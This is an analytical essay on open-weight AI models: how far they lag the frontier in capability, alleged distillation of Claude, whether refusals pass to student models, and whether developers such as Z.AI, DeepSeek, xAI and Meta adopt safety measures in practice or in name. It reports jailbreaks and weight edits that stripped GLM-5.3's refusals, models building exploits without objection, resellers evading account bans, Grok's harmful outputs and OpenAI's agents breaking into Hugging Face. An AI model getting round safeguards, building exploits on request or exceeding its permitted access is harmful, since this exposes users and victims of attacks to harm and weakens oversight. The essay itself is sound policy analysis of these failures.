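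How far open models lag in cyber skills seems to depend on the length of the task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as four-month-old models on UK AISI's short exercises, but on a long simulated attack it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months old. UK AISI warned that its estimate didn't predict whether open models would reproduce the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April 2026. Kimi K3, released in July, did not reproduce them. In tests by UK AISI and CAISI, it built no exploit that gave full control of the target in any of 41 tasks, while the most capable American models did so in 20 on average. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts Z.AI's GLM-5.3, which came later, 6 to 7 months behind on the cyber version of Epoch's index.

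Testers who run an open model through a third-party host sometimes get a degraded version, which makes open models look further behind the frontier than they are. UK AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models. Most lists of public benchmarks, by contrast, make trailing models look closer to the frontier than they are. Most of the evidence puts the strongest open models four to eight months behind.

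### Whether capability brings use

A more capable model doesn't always get more users, so benchmark gains alone can't reliably predict a rise in use. In late 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking outscored the original R1 on all eight of CAISI's benchmarks and gpt-oss on seven. Yet a month after release, it had a tenth as many downloads as R1 had at the same age, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss. K2 Thinking is so large that few people can run it, whereas gpt-oss fits on one graphics processor, and R1 had been famous around the world.

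Price may matter more. At the developers' advertised rates, one long run on UK AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (Axios, 2026) reports that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places on OpenRouter by weekly traffic, partly because most corporate work doesn't need the smartest model. OpenRouter's figures overstate their popularity, since most people who use Claude don't access it through OpenRouter. These models are cheap mostly because of efficient design and low pricing, which have little to do with published safety training.

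Open models have also become useful for more kinds of work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's revenue. Attackers get the same improvement. For six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes that Mozilla had published, but not yet sent to users, into working one-click exploits.

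### What the catch-up is owed to

The history doesn't fit very well with the idea that followers catch up because leading laboratories publish their methods. OpenAI described GPT-3 in detail in 2020. Two early attempts to build something like it, Huawei's PanGu-α and EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B, seem to have fallen short, and Meta's OPT-175B, a downloadable model of comparable size and ability, came almost two years after GPT-3. By contrast, OpenAI kept its training of o1 largely secret, and several companies had reasoning models within months. In biology, a small academic team came fairly close to matching AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, before DeepMind had published the details.

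Companies can therefore catch up without a published recipe once they know that something works. Even with a recipe, they can fail if they lack computing, data or skilled people. Developers who start from the same earlier research also often arrive at the same idea independently. All of this lowers counterfactual adoption for a technique that makes models more useful, because other companies have a strong reason to look for it themselves.

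Epoch AI thinks computing is the biggest factor. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.AI combined. Followers can compensate by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or training on the leaders' outputs. Epoch AI doubts that the first two favour followers much, because leaders also invent and copy. MiniMax and Z.AI still use more computing for experiments than for their final training runs, which suggests that a company that reads about a method still has to work to make it function.

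A rough calculation shows how little may be left for published methods to explain. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on Epoch's index in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5 scored 150.0. By Epoch's estimates, which are speculative for GPT-5, Moonshot used about an eleventh of the computing. Suppose the savings multiply:

$$11 \approx m_{\text{distillation}} \times m_{\text{everything else}}$$

If distillation cut the computing needed by a factor of three, everything else together must have cut it by a factor of about 3.7. If distillation cut it by a factor of six, the most that Epoch's evidence allows across broad skills, everything else cut it by a factor of less than two. That remainder has to include the effects of better architecture, cleaner data, the talent of Moonshot's staff and half a year of progress across the field, as well as any published method.

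RLHF probably contributes almost nothing to that remainder, because both companies use some form of it, and a technique that helps leader and follower equally doesn't change the gap between them. This also makes the lag a poor measure of capability spillover. If a published technique made every model 20% more useful, the follower would still be four months behind, but a fraudster using its model would have a better tool than before. Published safety techniques may therefore explain little of the catching up and still have made the followers' products much better.

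How much a published technique improves followers' models depends on what they would have used otherwise. In 2022 the alternative to RLHF might have been plain imitation, and OpenAI's labellers clearly preferred RLHF's outputs. By 2026 RLHF is four years old and developers can choose among several substitutes, so withholding a new refinement of it would hold them back much less. Publishing a technique today probably makes followers' models much more useful only if it opens up a new kind of training, as reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers did.

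### Training on a leader's answers

Distillation transfers abilities without any published method. DeepSeek did it to its own R1, training smaller Qwen models on 800,000 of R1's answers, about 4 billion tokens in total. The results, in per cent, appear in Epoch AI's essay:

| Model | AIME, competition mathematics | MATH, easier mathematics | GPQA, graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
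| Distilled, 32 billion parameters | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Distilled, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

Even the smallest student model did well on the easier mathematics but scored only 33.8% on GPQA, where guessing would earn 25%. Distillation seems to transfer ways of working better than knowledge. Epoch AI also notes that distilled models may be tuned to particular benchmarks, and that developers still have to run their own large-scale reinforcement learning to get reasoning that holds up in many settings.

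In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers allegedly went through resellers that spread requests over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned.

| Developer | Exchanges | What the prompts sought |
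|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers against rubrics, politically safe rewrites |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use |

If an exchange averages 10,000 tokens, the figure Epoch AI used for MiniMax, then MiniMax collected at least 100 billion tokens, Moonshot about 34 billion and DeepSeek 1.5 billion. MiniMax's and Moonshot's totals are many times what DeepSeek needed to distil R1. The amount DeepSeek allegedly collected is less than it needed to distil R1, and could explain only a small part of its models' ability.

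The requests attributed to DeepSeek are directly relevant to safety techniques. If DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics, as Anthropic says, it was using Claude as a reward model, the central component of RLHF, without having to build one. Anthropic also says that DeepSeek asked Claude for acceptable alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to teach its own models to steer away from censored topics. If so, DeepSeek was using a leading developer's model to help meet a Chinese legal requirement.

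Anthropic says it traced the campaigns through internet addresses, payment methods and account data, some of which matched the profiles of particular staff. It competes with all three companies, supports export controls and presented the findings as an argument for them. Outsiders can't inspect the account data.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, made a more specific claim in July 2026, a few days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. He wrote that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model through an internal platform that switched between access methods to avoid detection. Moonshot had not responded when NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* reported this. The Chinese government had earlier called such complaints by American companies groundless, according to The Insider's *Белый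 дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*.

Kratsios gave no evidence with his statement. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers pointed this out and that some credited K3's technical innovations instead. One pseudonymous commentator quoted by NDTV thought the timing didn't fit, because Moonshot was already testing K3 internally in April or May, before Fable had been available for long enough. That objection is weaker than it seems, because developers can add training on another model's answers late in the process, and Anthropic says that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

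The best public evidence comes from K3's own answers, which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, analysed statistically. K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of them. This suggests that K3 learned from text that Claude wrote, but it doesn't show how Moonshot got it. The text may have come from the web, which has many conversations with Claude. K3 also recognised Anthropic's blackmail test by name, probably from public descriptions.

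K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, too many to pretrain on a few million conversations. Even if the allegation is true, distillation would explain some of K3's polish and skill with tools, but most of its knowledge came from Moonshot's own pretraining. Moonshot's access to computing power also matters, and Kratsios alleged that the company had used restricted Nvidia chips.

### Whether refusals pass to the student

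Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards of the model they copied, but the evidence is mixed. Vicuna and the models of Bianchi and colleagues learned to refuse requests by training on another model's text. But in Al Hasan and Biswas's audit, the 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 was much less safe than Alibaba's own version.

Whether a student model learns to refuse probably depends on the prompts. It learns this only if the teacher refuses something in the training data, and a developer that wants coding skill sends coding tasks. If one in a thousand of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges had ended in a refusal, that would be 13,000 examples, about as many as the harmlessness questions DeepSeek used for R1, and enough to have some effect. But a developer would probably delete them as failed answers, much as Hugging Face filtered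 unwanted answers out of the data for Zephyr.

A model that loses its teacher's refusals can still refuse harmful requests, because its developer can add refusals of its own. Even without Moonshot's filter, K3 refused most of the openly harmful prompts in Agarwal's tests. The larger loss is the system-level safeguards, because Claude's filters and account checks don't apply to a model that learned from Claude.

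### Filters that limit what a student can learn

Hacking ability may be an exception. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Claude's filters indirectly weakened K3's hacking. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced offensive cyber requests, so a dataset of Claude's answers would contain few responses to them, and a model trained on that dataset could match the leading models at programming without learning to build exploits. K3 earned 32.2% of the available points on the exploit benchmark, while the leading American models earned 76.2% with their system-level safeguards off.

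If this explanation is right, a hosted model's filter protects people from other companies' downloadable models as well as from misuse of the hosted model. Leading developers would then have a reason to filter dangerous skills even when a customer's intentions are harmless.

The institutes that ran the tests didn't propose this explanation, and several facts fit it poorly. GLM-5.2 did worse than K3, and open models were already 6 to 10 months behind on cyber tasks through most of 2025. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trailed badly on PortBench and on abstract puzzles, which no safety filter would block, so followers seem to struggle with unfamiliar, difficult tasks in general. GLM-5.3 was also more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing exploits, so a follower can evidently acquire this skill in other ways.

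A better test would compare K3 with the leading models on harmless private coding tasks as hard as the exploit tasks. If K3 fell just as far behind on those, the filters would explain little of its gap on the exploit tasks. Moonshot could answer the question more directly by publishing what it trained on.

### Methods that flow back to the leaders

Followers also publish methods that leaders can use. DeepSeek developed multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to keep track of earlier text, and an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT needs an additional model that predicts how well an answer is likely to score, so that training can reward answers that beat expectations. GRPO drops the additional model. The model in training writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer gets an advantage

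$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s_r}$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's reward, and $\bar{r}$ and $s_r$ are the group's average and standard deviation. Suppose that two of eight answers to a mathematics problem are right and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones slightly less so.

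GRPO shows how hard it is to credit an improvement to safety research. OpenAI developed the earlier algorithm, PPO, for reinforcement learning in general, and safety researchers helped show that it worked on language models. DeepSeek then modified it to need less computation and used the new version, GRPO, to train models to reason. The same procedure works whether the reward comes from a program that checks arithmetic or a model that scores harmlessness.

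Leading American laboratories disclose little about their training, so outsiders can't easily tell whether any of them use GRPO. Epoch AI points out that they follow published research closely, and they also exchange staff with smaller companies and universities. Even a leading laboratory is unlikely to discover every useful idea itself. A leader with ten times the computing can also run ten times as many experiments with a more efficient algorithm, so a method that a follower invents to save money may speed up the leaders' progress as much as it helps the follower catch up.

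## Adoption in name and adoption in practice

A developer can gain a good deal from copying a safety technique even if the technique barely works, because some customers will trust a developer more if it cites constitutional training in a technical report or signs a public pledge. Adoption is nominal when it appears in what a developer writes or signs but makes little difference to how its models behave or how it releases them.

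Adopting a safeguard in name only can increase harm. Suppose the less careful follower in the earlier example definitely adopts a safeguard, but it covers only 70% of use and stops only 5% of harmful requests there. The follower then completes 3.5% fewer harmful requests. If looking safer increases all use by 4%, including harmful use, the follower completes slightly more harmful requests than it did before adopting the safeguard. The original safeguard stopped half of harmful requests where it ran, so use had to grow by 54% to cancel the reduction.

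### Four tests of conduct

Outsiders can't see a developer's intentions, but they can check whether it does four things:

- It publishes safeguard results, which show how the model answers harmful and harmless requests. Capability scores don't count.
- It repairs known faults, so that a weakness outsiders have described is smaller in the next version.
- It delays or restricts a release at a cost, which means giving up sales, users or attention.
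- It submits to outside checks, ideally before release and by people who are free to publish what they find.

Outsiders can test an open-weight model after its release whether or not the developer wants them to, as CAISI did with Z.AI's GLM-5.2. Only outside checks before release are therefore good evidence of how the company handles safety, and only those checks can still change what it releases.

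### Safety scores that measure ability

A developer can publish results that look like safety and mostly measure something else. Ren and colleagues called this "safetywashing". The capability score that they compared with safety tests was, for model $i$,

$$c_i = \sum_j w_j z_{ij}$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the model's standardised result on capability benchmark $j$, and the weights $w_j$ are the ones that capture as much of the variation between models as a single number can.

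Like the preference tests, TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, tracked this score fairly closely, but resistance to jailbreaks did not. More capable models showed more hazardous knowledge when tested, which made them less safe by that measure.

Safety progress can be measured by subtracting the improvement that capability alone would predict. Suppose that, across many models, 10 extra points of capability usually come with 6 extra points on a truthfulness test. A company then announces a model that gains 15 points of capability and 8 of truthfulness. Capability alone would predict a truthfulness gain of 9, so the company's claim of an 8-point rise is accurate but doesn't show safety progress.

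In Nakao and Takemoto's later hospital test, larger models still tended to behave more safely. But while DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct request, nearly every attack on it succeeded. A developer can therefore also mislead people with a true result from a genuine safety test, if the test is much easier than the conditions the model will face in use.

### Z.AI and the GLM-5.3 delay

When Z.AI released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it reported no results on cyber capability, agent security or safeguards, according to CAISI. Two months later it announced GLM-5.3 and held back the weights for about two weeks, saying it needed to finish security assessments and strengthen its safeguards. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.AI said it had added screening of risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. The company also promised to reserve the most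 sensitive cyber functions for verified users.

Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as a reason to delay releasing weights before. He isn't disinterested, because Concordia AI wrote a risk framework with Z.AI, but a single earlier example would disprove his claim.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 June | Z.AI releases GLM-5.2 |
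| 8 July | CAISI reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of its exploit tasks |
| 14 August | Z.AI announces GLM-5.3 and holds back the weights |
| 25 or 28 August | Z.AI releases the weights |
| 17 September | CAISI publishes its assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities |
| 29 September | Anthropic publishes its tests |
| 29 October | The press reports Irregular's tests |
| 30 October | Japan's AI Safety Institute publishes its evaluation |

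The release date is uncertain because noze's *GLM-5.3* gives 25 August, three days before Z.AI's own deadline, while Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026) gives 28 August. Either way, the delay lasted at most two weeks, and all the outside results in the table came at least 20 days after anyone could download the model.

The delay probably cost Z.AI little. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.AI was already selling access to GLM-5.3 through subscriptions and its API before it released the weights. Until the release, no rival could host the model at a lower price, so the delay may even have earned Z.AI money. Few customers could have run the model themselves anyway, since it needs at least 217 GB of memory, according to Cornelißen's headline. KrASIA reported that Z.AI's shares fell 3.6% on the day of the announcement, but there is no evidence that the delay caused the fall.

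Z.AI also made an exception for a smaller version, the 320-billion-parameter GLM-5.3 Flash. It released that model's weights while the flagship's were still unavailable, using the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with a model.

Z.AI could enforce verified access only until it released the flagship's weights. Axios reported that the company acknowledged it could not control what people did with them afterwards. Hugging Face lets developers require people to request access before downloading a model, but Z.AI did not use this option. The site's record for *GLM-5.3* (2026) showed about 442,000 downloads by early September.

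The flagship's licence includes one new control. Certain companies that host the model for others must pass a security review by Z.AI if their revenue exceeds a threshold, according to ilsoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI*. noze's account suggests the threshold is $10 billion. The condition applies to a few of the largest cloud companies, which already have security teams. It doesn't apply to small hosts, and attackers would ignore it.

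### What Z.AI repaired

CAISI publicly reported in July that GLM-5.2 would build exploits without objection. In October, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (The Straits Times) reported that GLM-5.3 had refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks. The two tests were different, but Z.AI evidently hadn't fixed the weakness. The new model was also much better at building exploits, scoring 54.4% on ExploitBench by Z.AI's own figures, up from GLM-5.2's 24.4%.

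Z.AI might reply that this isn't a fault. Li Zixuan, who runs its global operations, responded to Anthropic's criticism by saying that companies widely use its models for defence. He said GLM-5.3 had helped protect 389 open-source projects and had found 4,249 vulnerabilities, according to TecnoAndroid's *GLM-5.3 di Z.ai*. At the August launch, the company reported 269 projects and 2,436 vulnerabilities. Nobody outside the company has confirmed these numbers, and finding vulnerabilities protects people only after someone fixes them. Still, if Z.AI thinks a model should do exploit work on request, its dispute with its critics is partly about policy, not only diligence.

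That defence doesn't cover everything, because Z.AI had said its protections would separate harmful uses from authorised testing, and so accepted that the model should refuse some users. Anthropic's researchers got past those protections most of the time with simple techniques. According to TecnoAndroid, they spent about €3,800 on computing to remove the refusals by editing the weights.

Z.AI did become more open about danger. In its model card for *GLM-5.3*, it reports three sets of cyber results and admits that cyber ability grew faster than it expected. But Z.AI also uses these results to advertise the model, and they appear in the same table as its coding scores. The card has no figures on refusals, jailbreaks or hijacking, and no findings from the security partners who had early access. Between June and August, Z.AI's conduct changed more than the protection for its users and their potential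 victims.

### DeepSeek and Moonshot

Outside review can lead developers to disclose more about safety. When DeepSeek revised its R1 paper for the journal *Nature*, it added detail on the model's safety in response to referees' comments. Its V4 report, which had no referees, has no safety section. An old jailbreak still worked on V4-Pro.

Moonshot is harder to classify. Its Kimi K2 report covered safety training, and its own service filters requests to Kimi K3. Moonshot offered K3 as a hosted service before releasing the weights, much as Z.AI later did. If Wagner is right, Moonshot did not publicly give safety as the reason for the delay. CAISI and UK AISI tested K3's hacking ability before the weights were released, but those tests reveal little about Moonshot's own conduct.

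### xAI and Meta

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has mostly repaired faults after public embarrassment. In May 2025 its chatbot Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and began publishing Grok's prompts. Two months later Grok praised Hitler on the social network X. Readers of the published prompts could see that xAI had recently told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and the company removed that line and apologised. It launched Grok 4 in the same week without a model card, and published one in August.

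Around the start of 2026, people used Grok to turn photographs of women and children into sexualised images. xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which gave up little revenue. It blocked edits that undress real people only after regulators in several countries had stepped in. xAI hosts Grok and could make each of these changes within days, so its record suggests that a developer with full control over its model can still be slow to add safeguards.

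Meta did more before release, publishing both violation rates and over-refusal rates for Llama 3 and supplying separate guard models. Its safeguards were weaker in new settings, such as the simulated hospital, where every Llama model carried out most of the harmful orders. Meta had seriously applied a published technique, but the technique didn't cover this use.

### Inkling and the moving baseline

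Thinking Machines Lab, an American company founded by former OpenAI staff, released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in the summer of 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes three kinds of test. Its own staff measured what the models knew about weapons and hacking and whether they could use that knowledge, and tried direct requests for harmful content. They also paired harmful prompts with similar but harmless ones in 17 languages, using text, images and audio.

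Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for bad responses to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage. The company also fine-tuned the models to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make them. This step matters most for models with downloadable weights, because a determined attacker can modify them, and tests of the original model reveal little about the modified version.

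Thinking Machines Lab concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It accepted that this comparison wasn't enough by itself, and so it also considered whether features such as easy customisation would make harm easier. But comparison with existing models is a standard that moves. If ten releases in a row each raise the risk by 5% over the one before, and everyone judges 5% immaterial, the total rises by 63%:

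$$1.05^{10} \approx 1.63$$

The baseline rose quickly in this case. When the company published its reasoning on 31 July, Kimi K3 had the highest ExploitBench score of the open-weight models on Z.AI's card, at 32.2%. Four weeks later, GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4%, was available to everyone. By the same comparison, a much more dangerous version of Inkling would now add nothing new.

The company also proposes releasing models in stages, starting with monitored access, then hosted fine-tuning or access for vetted defenders, and finally open weights when the evidence supports it. Inkling doesn't show whether the company would follow this plan, because the company judged the models safe enough to release in full. The real test will come when customers want a model but the company's own evidence counts against opening its weights.

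### A closed leader by the same tests

Anthropic publishes long system cards with refusal results. It has also kept its most capable hacking models from the general public, which loses it customers, although the exclusivity is also good advertising. Fasano and colleagues say that vetted defenders used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything comparable. That head start lasted four or five months. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 then built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

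Outside testers can also do more thorough checks at a closed company that cooperates. CAISI must have had the companies' help to test Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 with their filters off. But good results on these tests don't guarantee safety. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the same month that OpenAI gave CAISI this kind of access.

In the table, a dash means that there is no clear public evidence either way.

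| Model | Safeguard results | Repair of known faults | Delay or restriction at a cost | Checks before weights or general release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | Cyber capability only | Still refused no offensive tasks | Up to two weeks, while selling access | Security partners, findings not on the card |
| DeepSeek-V4 | No section in its report | An old jailbreak still worked | – | – |
| Kimi K3 | – | – | None on safety grounds, by Wagner's account | A few cyber tests by two institutes |
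| Grok 4 | Model card in August, after a July launch | After public outcry | – | – |
| Inkling | Comparison with other open-weight models | – | – | Four outside organisations |
| Mythos Preview | System card | – | Vetted organisations only | CAISI, without filters |

### Safety classifiers that anyone can download

Developers could show that their commitment to safety is real by running a guard model, since good ones are free. Meta released Llama Guard in December 2023. It is a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 that Meta fine-tuned to label prompts and answers as safe or unsafe and to identify the type of harm. Alibaba and others have since released their own guard models.

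For a company competing on price, running a guard beside a large model is a noticeable but not prohibitive expense. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, about 40 billion of which are active for each fragment of text. An 8-billion-parameter guard, the size of a later Llama Guard, would add about 1% to the memory and roughly a fifth to the computation if it read every fragment once.

Outsiders can rarely tell which developers run a guard classifier, because it leaves no trace in the model's weights. Z.AI says that it screens requests, and Moonshot's service clearly does. If DeepSeek's service has a filter, it did very little to stop FAR.AI's attacks. Some of the best-documented use of these classifiers is in research, where they grade other models' answers.

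The framework Z.AI wrote with Concordia AI recommends releasing a guard alongside open weights. However, Z.AI's GLM-5.3 card lists software for running the model but no guard, so a cautious business would have to find one itself.

Much of the responsibility then passes to the companies that host open models. In Hall's article *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face similarly argues that safety increasingly depends on the system around a model, such as an agent's permissions and whether it works in an isolated environment. Hall also cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August were Chinese and open-weight. Hosts that serve so much of this traffic could run a guard for all users, whatever the original developer did. The host in Agarwal's test, Together, did not run one for Kimi K3.

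### Pledges and grades

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Z.AI, then called Zhipu AI. They promised to publish, by the next summit in February 2025, how they would handle severe risks and when they would refuse to develop or deploy a model. Meta published a framework on time. xAI published a draft, promised a final version within three months, and released it after about six. Z.AI published nothing by the deadline and released a framework with Concordia AI in 2026.

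DeepSeek didn't sign the Seoul commitments, but in December 2024 it and 16 other Chinese companies made similar domestic commitments, which covered adversarial testing and transparency. Its V4 report suggests that the transparency commitment hasn't constrained it much. Chinese companies also have legal duties to the regulator, so a pledge may add little to what the law already requires, and they needn't publish what they show officials.

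The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, asks experts to grade companies in its AI Safety Index, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. In July 2025 Z.AI and DeepSeek each got an F. In December both got a D, the same as Meta and xAI, while Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a C+. This method rewards companies for documentation, and a better grade doesn't necessarily predict better releases. Six months after getting its D, Z.AI launched GLM-5.2 without publishing any safeguard results. The grades are more useful for identifying companies that disclose nothing.

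### How nominal adoption can become real

Nominal adoption may still be useful because it can lead to adoption in practice. To write a safety framework, a company has to put somebody in charge of it. That person acquires colleagues, a budget and a reason to object when a release date approaches. Competitors copy the format, and not having a framework starts to look odd. Once a company has made promises, journalists and regulators can also compare its conduct with them.

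Some evidence supports each step. xAI published Grok's prompts as a gesture after one scandal, and outsiders used them to find the instruction behind the next. Z.AI announced that it had delayed GLM-5.3 for two extra weeks of safety testing, which allowed The Straits Times to mention the testing in the same article as Irregular's finding that the model refused nothing. Wagner thinks risk management for open weights in China is becoming more sophisticated, and Z.AI's progress from signing a pledge to delaying a release fits his view.

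There is less evidence on whether any of this reduces harm. DeepSeek disclosed more about R1 when referees pressed it to, then less about V4 without that pressure, so developers don't always keep up a practice once outside pressure ends. A safety team can also spend its time producing documents instead of reducing harm. And a company that believes its own documents may release a dangerous model sooner, as Hendrycks and Mazeika's critics feared.

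Z.AI's next flagship model will be a fair test of the optimistic view. The company could publish refusal and jailbreak results with it, include a guard model, and let outside testers report their findings before releasing the weights. None of these steps would require a new technique, and the first two would cost less than Z.AI already spends on measuring how well its models hack.
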